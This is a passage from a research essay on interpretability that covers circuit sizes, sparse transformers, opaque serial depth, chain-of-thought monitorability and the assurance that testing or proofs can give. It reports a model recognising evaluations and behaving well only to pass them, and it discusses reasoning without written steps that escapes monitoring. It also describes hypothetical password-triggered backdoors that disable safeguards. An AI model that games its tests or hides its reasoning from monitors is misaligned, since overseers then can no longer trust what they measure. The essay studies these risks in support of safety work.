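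Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest circuits, using the Hitting Set relationship between sufficient and contrastive explanations. They listed groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the model's behaviour. When both guarantees are in force and the conditions above hold, every valid circuit must include at least one member of each group, so the size of the smallest set that does so is a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists. The number of groups to test rises from 4,991 with 31 neurons to about 1.7 × 10^17 with a million.

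The one-at-a-time search scales better. It took roughly 20 to 40 seconds per component, so a million components would take about eight months at 20 seconds each. But each query would take longer because it would be about a far larger network.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers rely on approximate methods to find circuits in large language models, and a circuit's size depends on which components they use. Early work often used whole attention heads, which produced circuits with few parts, each of them complicated. Sparse features are easier to interpret but more numerous. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier method for building circuits from such features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain behaviour.

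Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, each describe a model's computation on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation strength multiplied by the weights connecting the two. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

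A 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features before pruning, based on the 235 per token reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about a fifth. That would leave around 470 features. A person can study a graph of this size by grouping related features, but it is still far too large for a full table of removals.

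In companion work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same group judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One limitation is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they cannot show why the model attended to one token and not another. According to Gao and colleagues, later Anthropic work made progress by tracing attention patterns to pairs of features, but superposition across attention heads usually prevented simple attention circuits. They also point out that connections between features are noisy when averaged over many prompts, so finding a clean circuit requires analyzing each prompt separately.

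Building graphs for a whole task takes a lot of compute because most methods intervene on the model or compute gradients for every example. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead records the activations once and uses LASSO to predict later features from earlier ones. The nonzero coefficients become the edges. On a benchmark with known circuits, the method recovered them about as accurately as leading intervention-based methods, in much less time. The broader experiments used models with up to 9 billion weights. The method finds statistical dependencies but does not test whether the resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The compute it needs still grows with the square of the dictionary size, since two layers of 16,000 features each have 256 million possible connections between them.

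There is less evidence on how circuits change with model size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites work that followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. That work found that the same algorithms and types of component can persist even when different attention heads implement them. This would help in transferring an explanation from a small model to a larger one, but the same algorithm could still involve more components in the larger model.

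### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train models so that their circuits are small from the start. In their weight-sparse study, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The method also restricts activations, but less severely, keeping about a quarter of them at each point.

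Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model to search for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The pruning procedure learned which nodes to keep and froze the others at their average values. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the main vector. An edge was a single nonzero weight.

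At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. This difference held across a range of target losses, although higher accuracy required more edges in both kinds of model. The measured sizes are upper bounds, because pruning often left in nodes that the researchers could remove by hand.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. An early neuron detects that a string has opened, and another records which type of mark opened it. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so the researchers think it might be possible to understand them without first choosing a task. That looks harder for a circuit that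 counts nested brackets, because its six main channels have 283 edges.

A circuit with few nodes is also easier to analyze exactly if each node has few possible values. Twelve nodes with two values each have only 4,096 combinations for one token. Gao and colleagues tried forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which often worked but gave noisy results. Two values are too few for some nodes. One node in the bracket-counting circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

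Widening a sparse model while keeping its number of nonzero weights constant made it more capable and its circuits smaller. This suggests that circuits could stay small as models grow, but only if designers accept the extra computation that sparsity requires. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Part of this inefficiency seems unavoidable, because chips multiply dense blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones.

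Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, more than a thousand times as many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, but they hope to train an interpretable model at the level of GPT-3.

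They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then translating that change into the dense model's activations, made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training a sparse counterpart only for an important area such as deception or refusal, because covering everything a frontier model does would take too much compute.

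*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation of its role in one task may be incomplete.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 feed-forward neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active for any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons were enough to preserve 95% of that probability. Of 15 further examples, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to preserve the same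 share, and the median was 12.

These circuits include only feed-forward neurons and leave attention in place. Making neurons this sparse reduced capability relatively little. According to a formula fitted to 35 small models, lowering the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. Larger models may not follow this formula, especially on text more varied than children's stories.

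Small circuits for simple tasks may not combine into a small circuit for a complex one. Sheng and Fu studied models that choose the next step in short formal proofs, some requiring one rule and others a combination of rules. The circuits for proofs that combined rules included components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Disabling these extra components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on proofs that combined rules but left accuracy on single-rule proofs largely unchanged. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions.

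### Several circuits for one behaviour

The six-component network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is v₁, and the other four combine either copy of x₁ with either copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂. All five output x₂ on every input, but they suggest different accounts of how the network works, because v₁ never uses x₁, while v₂ and v₄ both do.

Finding one of these sufficient circuits shows that its components can produce the behaviour in isolation, but not which components the full network depends on. For example, v₂ and v₄ form a sufficient circuit without v₁, yet deleting v₁ while leaving the rest of the network in place makes the output always 0.

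The same problem occurs in language models. Sheng and Fu cite a 2026 study that searched for circuits with little overlap and concluded that several structurally different circuits can support the same task. The "eat" example may be a mild case of this. Removing its 11 neurons left the probability of "eat" at a fifth of its original value, so other neurons could still contribute to the prediction.

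Sheng and Fu's experiments show how the method of comparison can create apparent agreement. They extracted circuits from dense and sparse versions of an eight-layer transformer with about 416 million weights, including the zeros. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each version was high when they used a fixed rule to break tied scores in both versions, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and in some comparisons it was close to what chance would produce.

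For claims about a model's outputs, it does not matter which of the rival circuits we use, provided the circuit provably matches the model on every input. We can then check the circuit's outputs instead of the model's. Rival circuits are a serious problem, however, for claims about mechanism, such as "the model does not use information about the user's nationality". Finding one sufficient circuit that ignores nationality cannot establish this, because the full model may also contain another that uses it. A developer who disables one circuit for a dangerous behaviour may also find that another can still produce it.

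Researchers have tested most circuits found in language models on samples from one task, so these tests don't show that the circuits explain the model's behavior on other inputs. If a component reacts only to a secret phrase that the sample does not include, freezing it at its average value will barely affect the model's output on the sample. The pruning procedure will then discard it, and the remaining circuit will look small and accurate even though it omits the model's reaction to the phrase.

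A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, takes the components that an explanation treats as irrelevant and replaces their values with values from other inputs. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. However, they found that deleting a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on the circuit's task, which is evidence that the model uses those components.

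The researchers also used the bracket-counting circuit to predict a failure that the original task had not revealed. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

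## Whether these quantities must grow with the model

Most measurements so far come from small research models or from models that newer ones have surpassed. To judge how these quantities would change in more capable models, we also need general reasons to expect them to grow or stay small. Three arguments support different conclusions. The first is that everything about a model grows with its ability. The second is that a single decision uses only a small part of the model, however large the rest becomes. The third is that making one quantity small makes another large.

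### More knowledge and longer descriptions

The argument for growth has four steps.

1. More capable models store more facts and contain more mechanisms.
2. A complete description of a model must cover all of them.
3. Complete descriptions therefore get longer as models become more capable.
4. Explanations of single decisions therefore get longer too.

For facts, step 1 has good support. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that the models could store 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight was rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which the study estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

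Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data instead. Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can reproduce it only by storing it. Models in the GPT family could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar test with random labels. The rate depends on the set-up, but in each study capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

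At 2 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights could hold about 5.6 trillion bits, or 700 gigabytes, as much as 700,000 books of a million characters each. This estimate is rough because the 2-bit rate comes from far smaller models, and mixture-of-experts layers may have a different rate.

Step 2 follows from counting. N bits can encode 2^N different sets of facts, but fewer than 2^N descriptions are shorter than N bits, so if every description were that short, some sets would have to share one. A description that lets us recover every fact therefore needs about N bits.

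The evidence is weaker for mechanisms because no comparable measurement exists. A general rule can also replace many memorised cases, which shortens the description. Morris and colleagues observed that once a model had filled its capacity, it began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples. A more capable model may therefore need fewer bits for each problem it can solve, but I know of no reason to expect the total number of bits to fall.

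Step 4 doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a model stores one yes-or-no fact about each of a million people and receives a person's identity as a 20-bit code. A complete description takes about a million bits, but the 20 bits of the code are always enough to explain the answer. Doubling the number of people doubles the description but adds only one bit to the explanation. So as a model learns more, anything that covers the whole model, such as a full feature dictionary or a circuit for all inputs, gets longer, but the explanation of a single decision need not grow much.

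### Local decisions and long reasoning

The argument that decisions stay local starts from sparse activation. Kimi K3 uses fewer than 2% of its experts for each token, and sparse dictionaries typically use at most a few hundred features to describe a token at one layer. If a decision comes from processing one token, its explanation only needs to include what was active for that token.

But current models make most of their important decisions over many tokens. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer and read it back as they continue. If a model with 60 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it applies layers 600,000 times in sequence, and each application can depend on the ones before it.

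The small parts of a model active for each token can also add up to most of the model over many tokens. If the routers in Kimi K3 chose 16 of 896 experts evenly at random, an average of fewer than one expert per layer would remain unused after 400 tokens. Real routers favour some experts for a given subject, so coverage would grow more slowly, but a 10,000-token chain provides many more chances for the remaining experts to be used.

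Reasoning length is therefore another candidate parameter. It could make explanation tractable only in combination with a limit on what happens in each pass, because a network can encode a 3-SAT formula in a single pass without writing anything.

Reasoning also gets longer as problems get larger. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested one family of models on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The number of tokens grew as a power of problem size, and larger models did not systematically need fewer tokens. However, they solved larger problems, so a developer who uses a more capable model for harder work should expect longer reasoning.

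Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka has argued that stronger models need less text because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. His evidence includes GPT-5.6 Luna using 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 华尔街见闻's translation of his article. Both findings could be right, since better training may shorten the reasoning for a given problem while harder problems lengthen it.

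### What written reasoning makes local

Written reasoning could make a long computation easier to explain, because it divides the computation at points that people can read. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers holds 114,688 bits. If the model does its reasoning in the text, we can explain each statement from earlier statements instead of following 600,000 layers at once.

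*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposed a way to measure how much sequential computation the text leaves out. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through something readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, specified which outputs count as readable. Roughly, they must be tokens whose meaning comes from training on human text or similar material, and later training must not turn them into a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, the depth is about

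L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding d numbers in pairs takes log₂ d rounds. With 60 layers, a width of 7,168 and a million tokens, the depth is about 5,300 elementary steps. A path through all 10,000 tokens of reasoning could have 53 million, but it would pass through readable text at every token.

Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models rose with roughly the fourth root of the number of active weights, so a model with 16 times as many active weights was about twice as deep. They estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if the usual trends continued. Kimi K3 is deeper than expected for its size because its attention design adds sequential steps.

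What a model can do without writing can grow quickly even when its depth grows slowly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

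*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lowering it is the main aim of pretraining. Lower perplexity is a cause that has little to do with depth. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

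OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation in Astra is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, most of the improvement in unwritten reasoning must come from doing more in a similar number of steps, presumably by working on several parts of a problem in parallel. The circuit that produces a single token may therefore be growing even though the number of layers hardly changes. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured circuits, but it weakens the idea that one pass through a model is a small, fixed amount of computation to explain.

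The argument for locality therefore holds only in part. A step can be local when the text before it contains the actual reasons for it, but this becomes less safe to assume as models become able to do more without writing.

### Two functions with opposite costs

According to the trade-off argument, a task requires a certain amount of work, so if one quantity shrinks, another must grow. Two simple functions show how this can happen.

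The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1. A circuit can compute it by reading the bits one at a time and storing only whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so its width doesn't grow with n. But every sufficient explanation of an output must include all n bits, because changing any omitted bit would change the output.

The other function checks a list of m conditions and outputs yes if at least one of them holds. Each condition requires three facts, and no two conditions share a fact. If the answer is yes, the three facts of any condition that holds are a sufficient explanation, however long the list is. But the circuit must grow with the list, because the answer can depend on any of the 3m facts, and combining that many inputs into one output takes at least 3m − 1 two-input gates, or 2,999 for 1,000 conditions.

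| Quantity | Parity of n bits | List of m conditions, answer yes | List of m conditions, answer no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient explanation | n | 3 | m |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | 1 | Number of conditions that hold | 1 to 3 |
| Two-input gates needed | n − 1 | 3m − 1 | 3m − 1 |

The explanation of a no answer is long because it must include a false fact from every condition. A safety filter that checks for many kinds of danger has this form. The explanation for blocking a message can be short, but a full explanation for allowing one must rule out every danger on the list.

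Parity also shows that reducing depth can increase size. If we replace the long chain with a list of conditions like the one above, the list needs a separate condition for each input with an odd number of 1s. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 conditions with 20 facts each.

Written reasoning can also make the explanation of each step smaller by splitting the computation into more steps. A model could compute the parity of n bits by writing down the running answer after each bit. Each new token would then depend only on the previous running answer and the next bit. The explanation of each step would have two units for any n, but there would be n steps, and the explanation of the final answer in terms of the original input would still have n units.

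These examples do not show that at least one of these quantities must always be large, since every quantity in the table is small for a function that ignores all but three of its inputs. The lookup with 20-bit codes is less trivial because its explanations stay short while its circuit grows, and it gives both yes and no answers.

Small explanations limit how many units we need to read to find a model's answer. Suppose that every decision of a model with yes-or-no inputs, whether yes or no, has a sufficient explanation with at most k units. An explanation for yes and an explanation for no must give different values to at least one unit, because otherwise one input could match both. To find the model's answer, we choose any explanation for yes that agrees with the units read so far, read the rest of its units, and repeat. Each round reads at least one new unit from every explanation for no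 that is still possible. After k rounds, those explanations have no unread units, so the answer is settled after reading at most k² units.

This procedure is a decision tree of depth k², which can refer to at most 2^(k²) − 1 different units. If three units were always enough (k = 3), the model could use no more than 511 of its inputs and would ignore the rest on every prompt. With k = 5, the maximum is more than 33 million. Explanations can therefore stay short even when inputs are very long, provided that each decision depends on only a few parts of the input. A task like parity, where the answer depends on every input, cannot have short sufficient explanations in any model that performs it correctly.

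### Whether training or design could set a limit

The toy functions suggest a distinction between quantities that depend on a model's decisions and those that depend on how it computes them. Two networks that make the same decision on every input have the same sufficient and contrastive explanations, so training can make these smaller only by changing some decisions. That may be harmless if the changes affect only inputs the model will never receive, but no training method can give parity a short sufficient explanation.

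Two networks can produce the same outputs with very different widths, numbers of active experts and circuit sizes. Designers can fix any of these quantities in advance and then measure how much ability is lost or how much more computation is needed. The number of layers is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether such quantities must grow. Standard transformers have become deeper only slowly, staying within a narrow range of depths while their capability rose. According to Sheffield and colleagues, developers instead obtained more sequential computation by having models write longer reasoning.

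Such a limit holds only if the design stays the same. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times, which adds sequential computation without adding weights. Its opaque depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. A model that feeds its internal vectors back to itself instead of writing text would multiply its opaque depth by the number of reasoning steps. In the 60-layer example above, 10,000 such steps would increase opaque depth from 5,300 to 53 million.

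For other designs, the opaque depth depends on whether we count the model's intermediate states as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds. The model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

Sparse activation saves money because the computation for a token depends mainly on the active weights. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the active share low, and Kimi K3 uses about a twenty-seventh of its weights for each token. This doesn't give them a reason to keep the number of active experts or weights low. Sparse weights, by contrast, currently make training and running a model at least 100 times as expensive for the same ability, so a developer would need a strong safety reason,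 a legal requirement or better chips to choose them.

Written reasoning also uses more computation, because each token takes another pass through the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation to answer. Competition on price therefore favours shorter reasoning and more computation per pass. After reports that Astra uses loops, Kahn (2026) described the design's efficiency and the concern that it would make reasoning opaque, in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. Raschka doubts that loops explain why Astra is harder to monitor, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

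OpenAI has suggested that developers could slow AI progress by agreeing on a limit on perplexity. Because perplexity is linked to unwritten reasoning, the limit might restrain that too. Capability would probably keep rising. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). Better training after pretraining could account for much of that rise.

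This is perhaps the best evidence that capability can rise while an internal quantity stays fixed. However, Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to find other ways to improve. New architectures could also increase unwritten reasoning at the same perplexity. A developer who kept to the cap would progress about half as fast, so competitors would have to accept the cap too.

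Training can also shape the written reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The reward makes the text a better guide to the answer, but it does not limit how much the model computes between tokens.

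## What assurance could rest on a small parameter

Short explanations and informative reasoning text make a model safer only if they support a claim that someone needs to rely on. Suppose a company lets an AI model read suppliers' documents and approve payments, and it is worried about fraud. It might want assurance, meaning a supported argument that the system meets a stated claim under stated conditions, for three kinds of claim:

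- A causal claim is about one decision. For example, the model approved this payment because a paragraph in the supplier's letter confirmed the order.
- A universal claim is about every input in a stated domain. For example, on documents of up to ten pages, the model never approves a payment to an unconfirmed account.
- A rate claim is about frequency. For example, on documents like last year's, the model makes this mistake less than once in 10,000 cases.

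A small parameter helps most directly with causal claims. If the letter has 20 paragraphs, about a million runs are enough to explain exactly how the output depends on which paragraphs are present. That explanation covers only one letter and one kind of change to it, which may be enough for an investigator who wants to know why a payment went wrong. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system needs a universal claim or a rate claim.

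### The argument against proving "never"

Interpretability may be unable to establish universal claims about frontier models, because such claims cover every input in a domain. Deciding whether any input leads to a given output is as hard as 3-SAT, even for networks with one hidden layer. A small parameter removes this difficulty only if a theorem shows that the problem is tractable for the model when that parameter is small, and someone can show that the parameter's value is small. No known parameter meets both conditions for a frontier model that reads free text.

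The argument is weaker when the domain is small. If the company replaces free text with a form of ten fields with four options each, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. The company can run the model on all of them, with any random choices fixed, and prove the universal claim without understanding the network.

The company could also enforce the rule outside the model, with a short program that rejects payments to accounts missing from an approved list. The universal claim then depends on that program and the list, whatever the model does. This works only for harms that a simple program can recognise, such as a payment to an unapproved account, and not for subtly misleading advice.

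### Worst cases and trained networks

For larger domains, the natural objection is that worst-case hardness is weak evidence about networks produced by ordinary training. The main precedent is SAT solvers, which routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from chip and software verification even though 3-SAT is NP-hard.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours includes three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². There are 2^7825 such colourings, but the solver took only about two days on 800 processor cores.

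Solvers can also fail on small formulas. Standard solvers without special techniques need exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes. The size of a formula is a poor guide to its difficulty, and researchers have not found a single parameter that reliably predicts which formulas are easy.

Verification has achieved less for neural networks. One of the largest networks in the public competitions for verification tools is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many. The questions about VGG-16 also cover only how it responds to small changes in particular images.

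The range of inputs that a guarantee covers can affect explanation time more than the network's size does. In the merging experiments described earlier, the traffic-sign network took almost 13 times as long to explain as a photograph network seven times its size, probably in part because the traffic-sign guarantees covered pixel changes ten times as large. Even the larger range is a tiny part of the input space. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can change by up to 0.01 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, the allowed images fill at most about 10^(−1332) of the space of all images.

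When a verification tool finishes, its result holds for that network, however hard verification is in the worst case. Proofs about some trained networks are therefore possible. But if the tool runs out of time, the developer has no result to rely on, and a new model may be harder to verify than the last one.

It also assumes that nobody deliberately made the network difficult to analyze. Suppose a dishonest developer builds in a circuit that applies a cryptographic hash function to a password in the prompt, compares the result with a stored value, and disables the model's safeguards if they match. Such functions are designed so that nobody can work backwards from the stored value to the password. An investigator could find this circuit, understand every component, and still be unable to say whether any password of up to 20 characters activates it. Finding the circuit would be a good reason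 to reject the model, but someone can understand a small mechanism completely and still be unable to settle a claim about all its inputs.

### What random tests can establish

Rate claims are much easier to support because their cost does not depend on the size of the model's input space or the complexity of its circuits. If we draw inputs independently from the population we care about, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests needed to estimate an error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong:

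n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10^(−6), this is about 72,500 tests. The same number is enough for any model that we can run and whose errors we can recognise.

Suppose the model has a dangerous behaviour that one input in a billion triggers. The chance of seeing it at least once in 72,500 tests is about 1 in 14,000. If the model answers a billion requests a day, users will trigger it about once a day.

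Ruling out a failure rate takes fewer tests when none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, so ruling out a rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p tests. The table assumes δ = 10^(−6), 1,000 tokens per test and Fable 5.1's input price.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
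| 1 in 100 | 1,375 | $14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 138,000 | $1,380 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 million | $138,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 13.8 billion | $138 million |

These figures apply only to the population we draw the tests from. An attacker chooses prompts deliberately, so a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text may occur in every prompt the attacker sends.

The model must also behave the same way in tests as in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this assumption failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.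 More tests of the same kind would only have increased confidence in the wrong rate. Interpretability allowed researchers to correct it, although the new figure was still an estimate because the subtraction only partly removed the effect of test awareness.

### When small explanations would be enough

Random tests could support a universal claim if we knew that explanations were always small. Suppose that whenever a model with yes-or-no inputs does X, that behavior has a sufficient explanation with at most k input units. Every input with the same values for those units then also leads to X. A uniformly random input matches those values with a probability of at least 2^(−k), so X happens either on no input or on at least one in 2^k.

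With k = 10, about 14,100 random tests without X would show, with the same confidence as before, that the model never does X, regardless of the number of input units. Free text would need far more tests, because a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 rarely matches the one required. Even explanations of two tokens would need about 1.4 × 10^11 tests.

The bound on k is hard to establish. For any 3-SAT formula, one can build a network that does X exactly when the input satisfies the formula and k + 1 extra units are all on. Every sufficient explanation for X must include all the extra units, because switching off any of them prevents X. So the statement "whenever the network does X, it has an explanation with at most k units" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking the bound is therefore coNP-hard, like the original question. Measuring k on a sample of decisions does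 not avoid this problem, because rare decisions outside the sample may have long explanations.

Anyone with a model's design can easily check other quantities, such as its width, its number of layers and the number of experts it uses per token. But explanation can be hard even for networks of width 4 or with one active expert, so showing that these quantities are small doesn't establish a universal claim of tractability. The main exception is the number of input units, because a system designer can fix both the units and their allowed values in advance, which is why the form with ten fields works.

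### Proofs based on how a model works

If researchers know a network's mechanism, they may be able to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without running it on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer, a width of 32 and 8,320 weights. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also run each model on all of them to compute its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

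The models' attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller. The models then copy the numbers they attend to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

One proof by Gross and colleagues uses the fact that the model's output is a sum of contributions from a few separate paths. For this architecture, they prove that the model answers a sequence correctly if it answers all the simplified versions in a certain set correctly. Each version keeps the largest and last numbers and contains at most one other number from the sequence. For (7, 12, 40, 20), the versions include (7, 7, 40, 20) and (12, 40, 12, 20). The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, however long the sequences are.

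More compact proofs avoid even these combinations by considering only two numbers at a time and assuming the worst about the rest. They use the discovered mechanism to keep that assumption from being too pessimistic.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two, with averaging | 2^21 | 70.2% |
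| Combinations of two, without averaging | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The averaging step shows how knowledge of a model's structure can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a model adds two terms that both depend on y. When y = 1, the first is 10 and the second is within 0.1 of −10. When y = 0, the first is 0 and the second is within 0.1 of 0. The sum is therefore never below −0.1. But minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −10.1, for a bound of −10.1, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. If we move the average effect of y from the second term to the first, only the variation of 0.1 remains in the second term, and minimizing the terms separately gives a bound of −0.1.

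The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. With 20 numbers instead of four, running every input would take on the order of 10^40 operations, while the method based on combinations of three would take about 10^8, though the accuracy it guarantees might be different. Gross and colleagues tested their technique on another 604 models with various input lengths, all with the same simple architecture.

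These proofs establish rate claims. With a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not identify which ones. A random sample of 72,500 inputs would estimate the accuracy more precisely, to within one percentage point. A proof avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but this is a small advantage for a rate claim. The advantage would matter more if the bound reached 100%, because the proof would then establish that the model is correct on every input.

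The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is how errors add up. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, their sum will typically be about 1 in magnitude. A proof that cannot rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a sum of 100. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in models with one layer. The matrix that determines attention in their models is almost perfectly described by one direction, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when they separately approximated each of the matrices that produce it and assumed the worst about the errors, the accuracy they could guarantee became trivial.

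They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up across layers. If so, a frontier model could have a small, accurate circuit for some behaviour and still have no short proof based on it, because the proof must account for everything the circuit leaves out. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones that describe the typical case. This would make larger models easier to handle but give up protection against unusual inputs.

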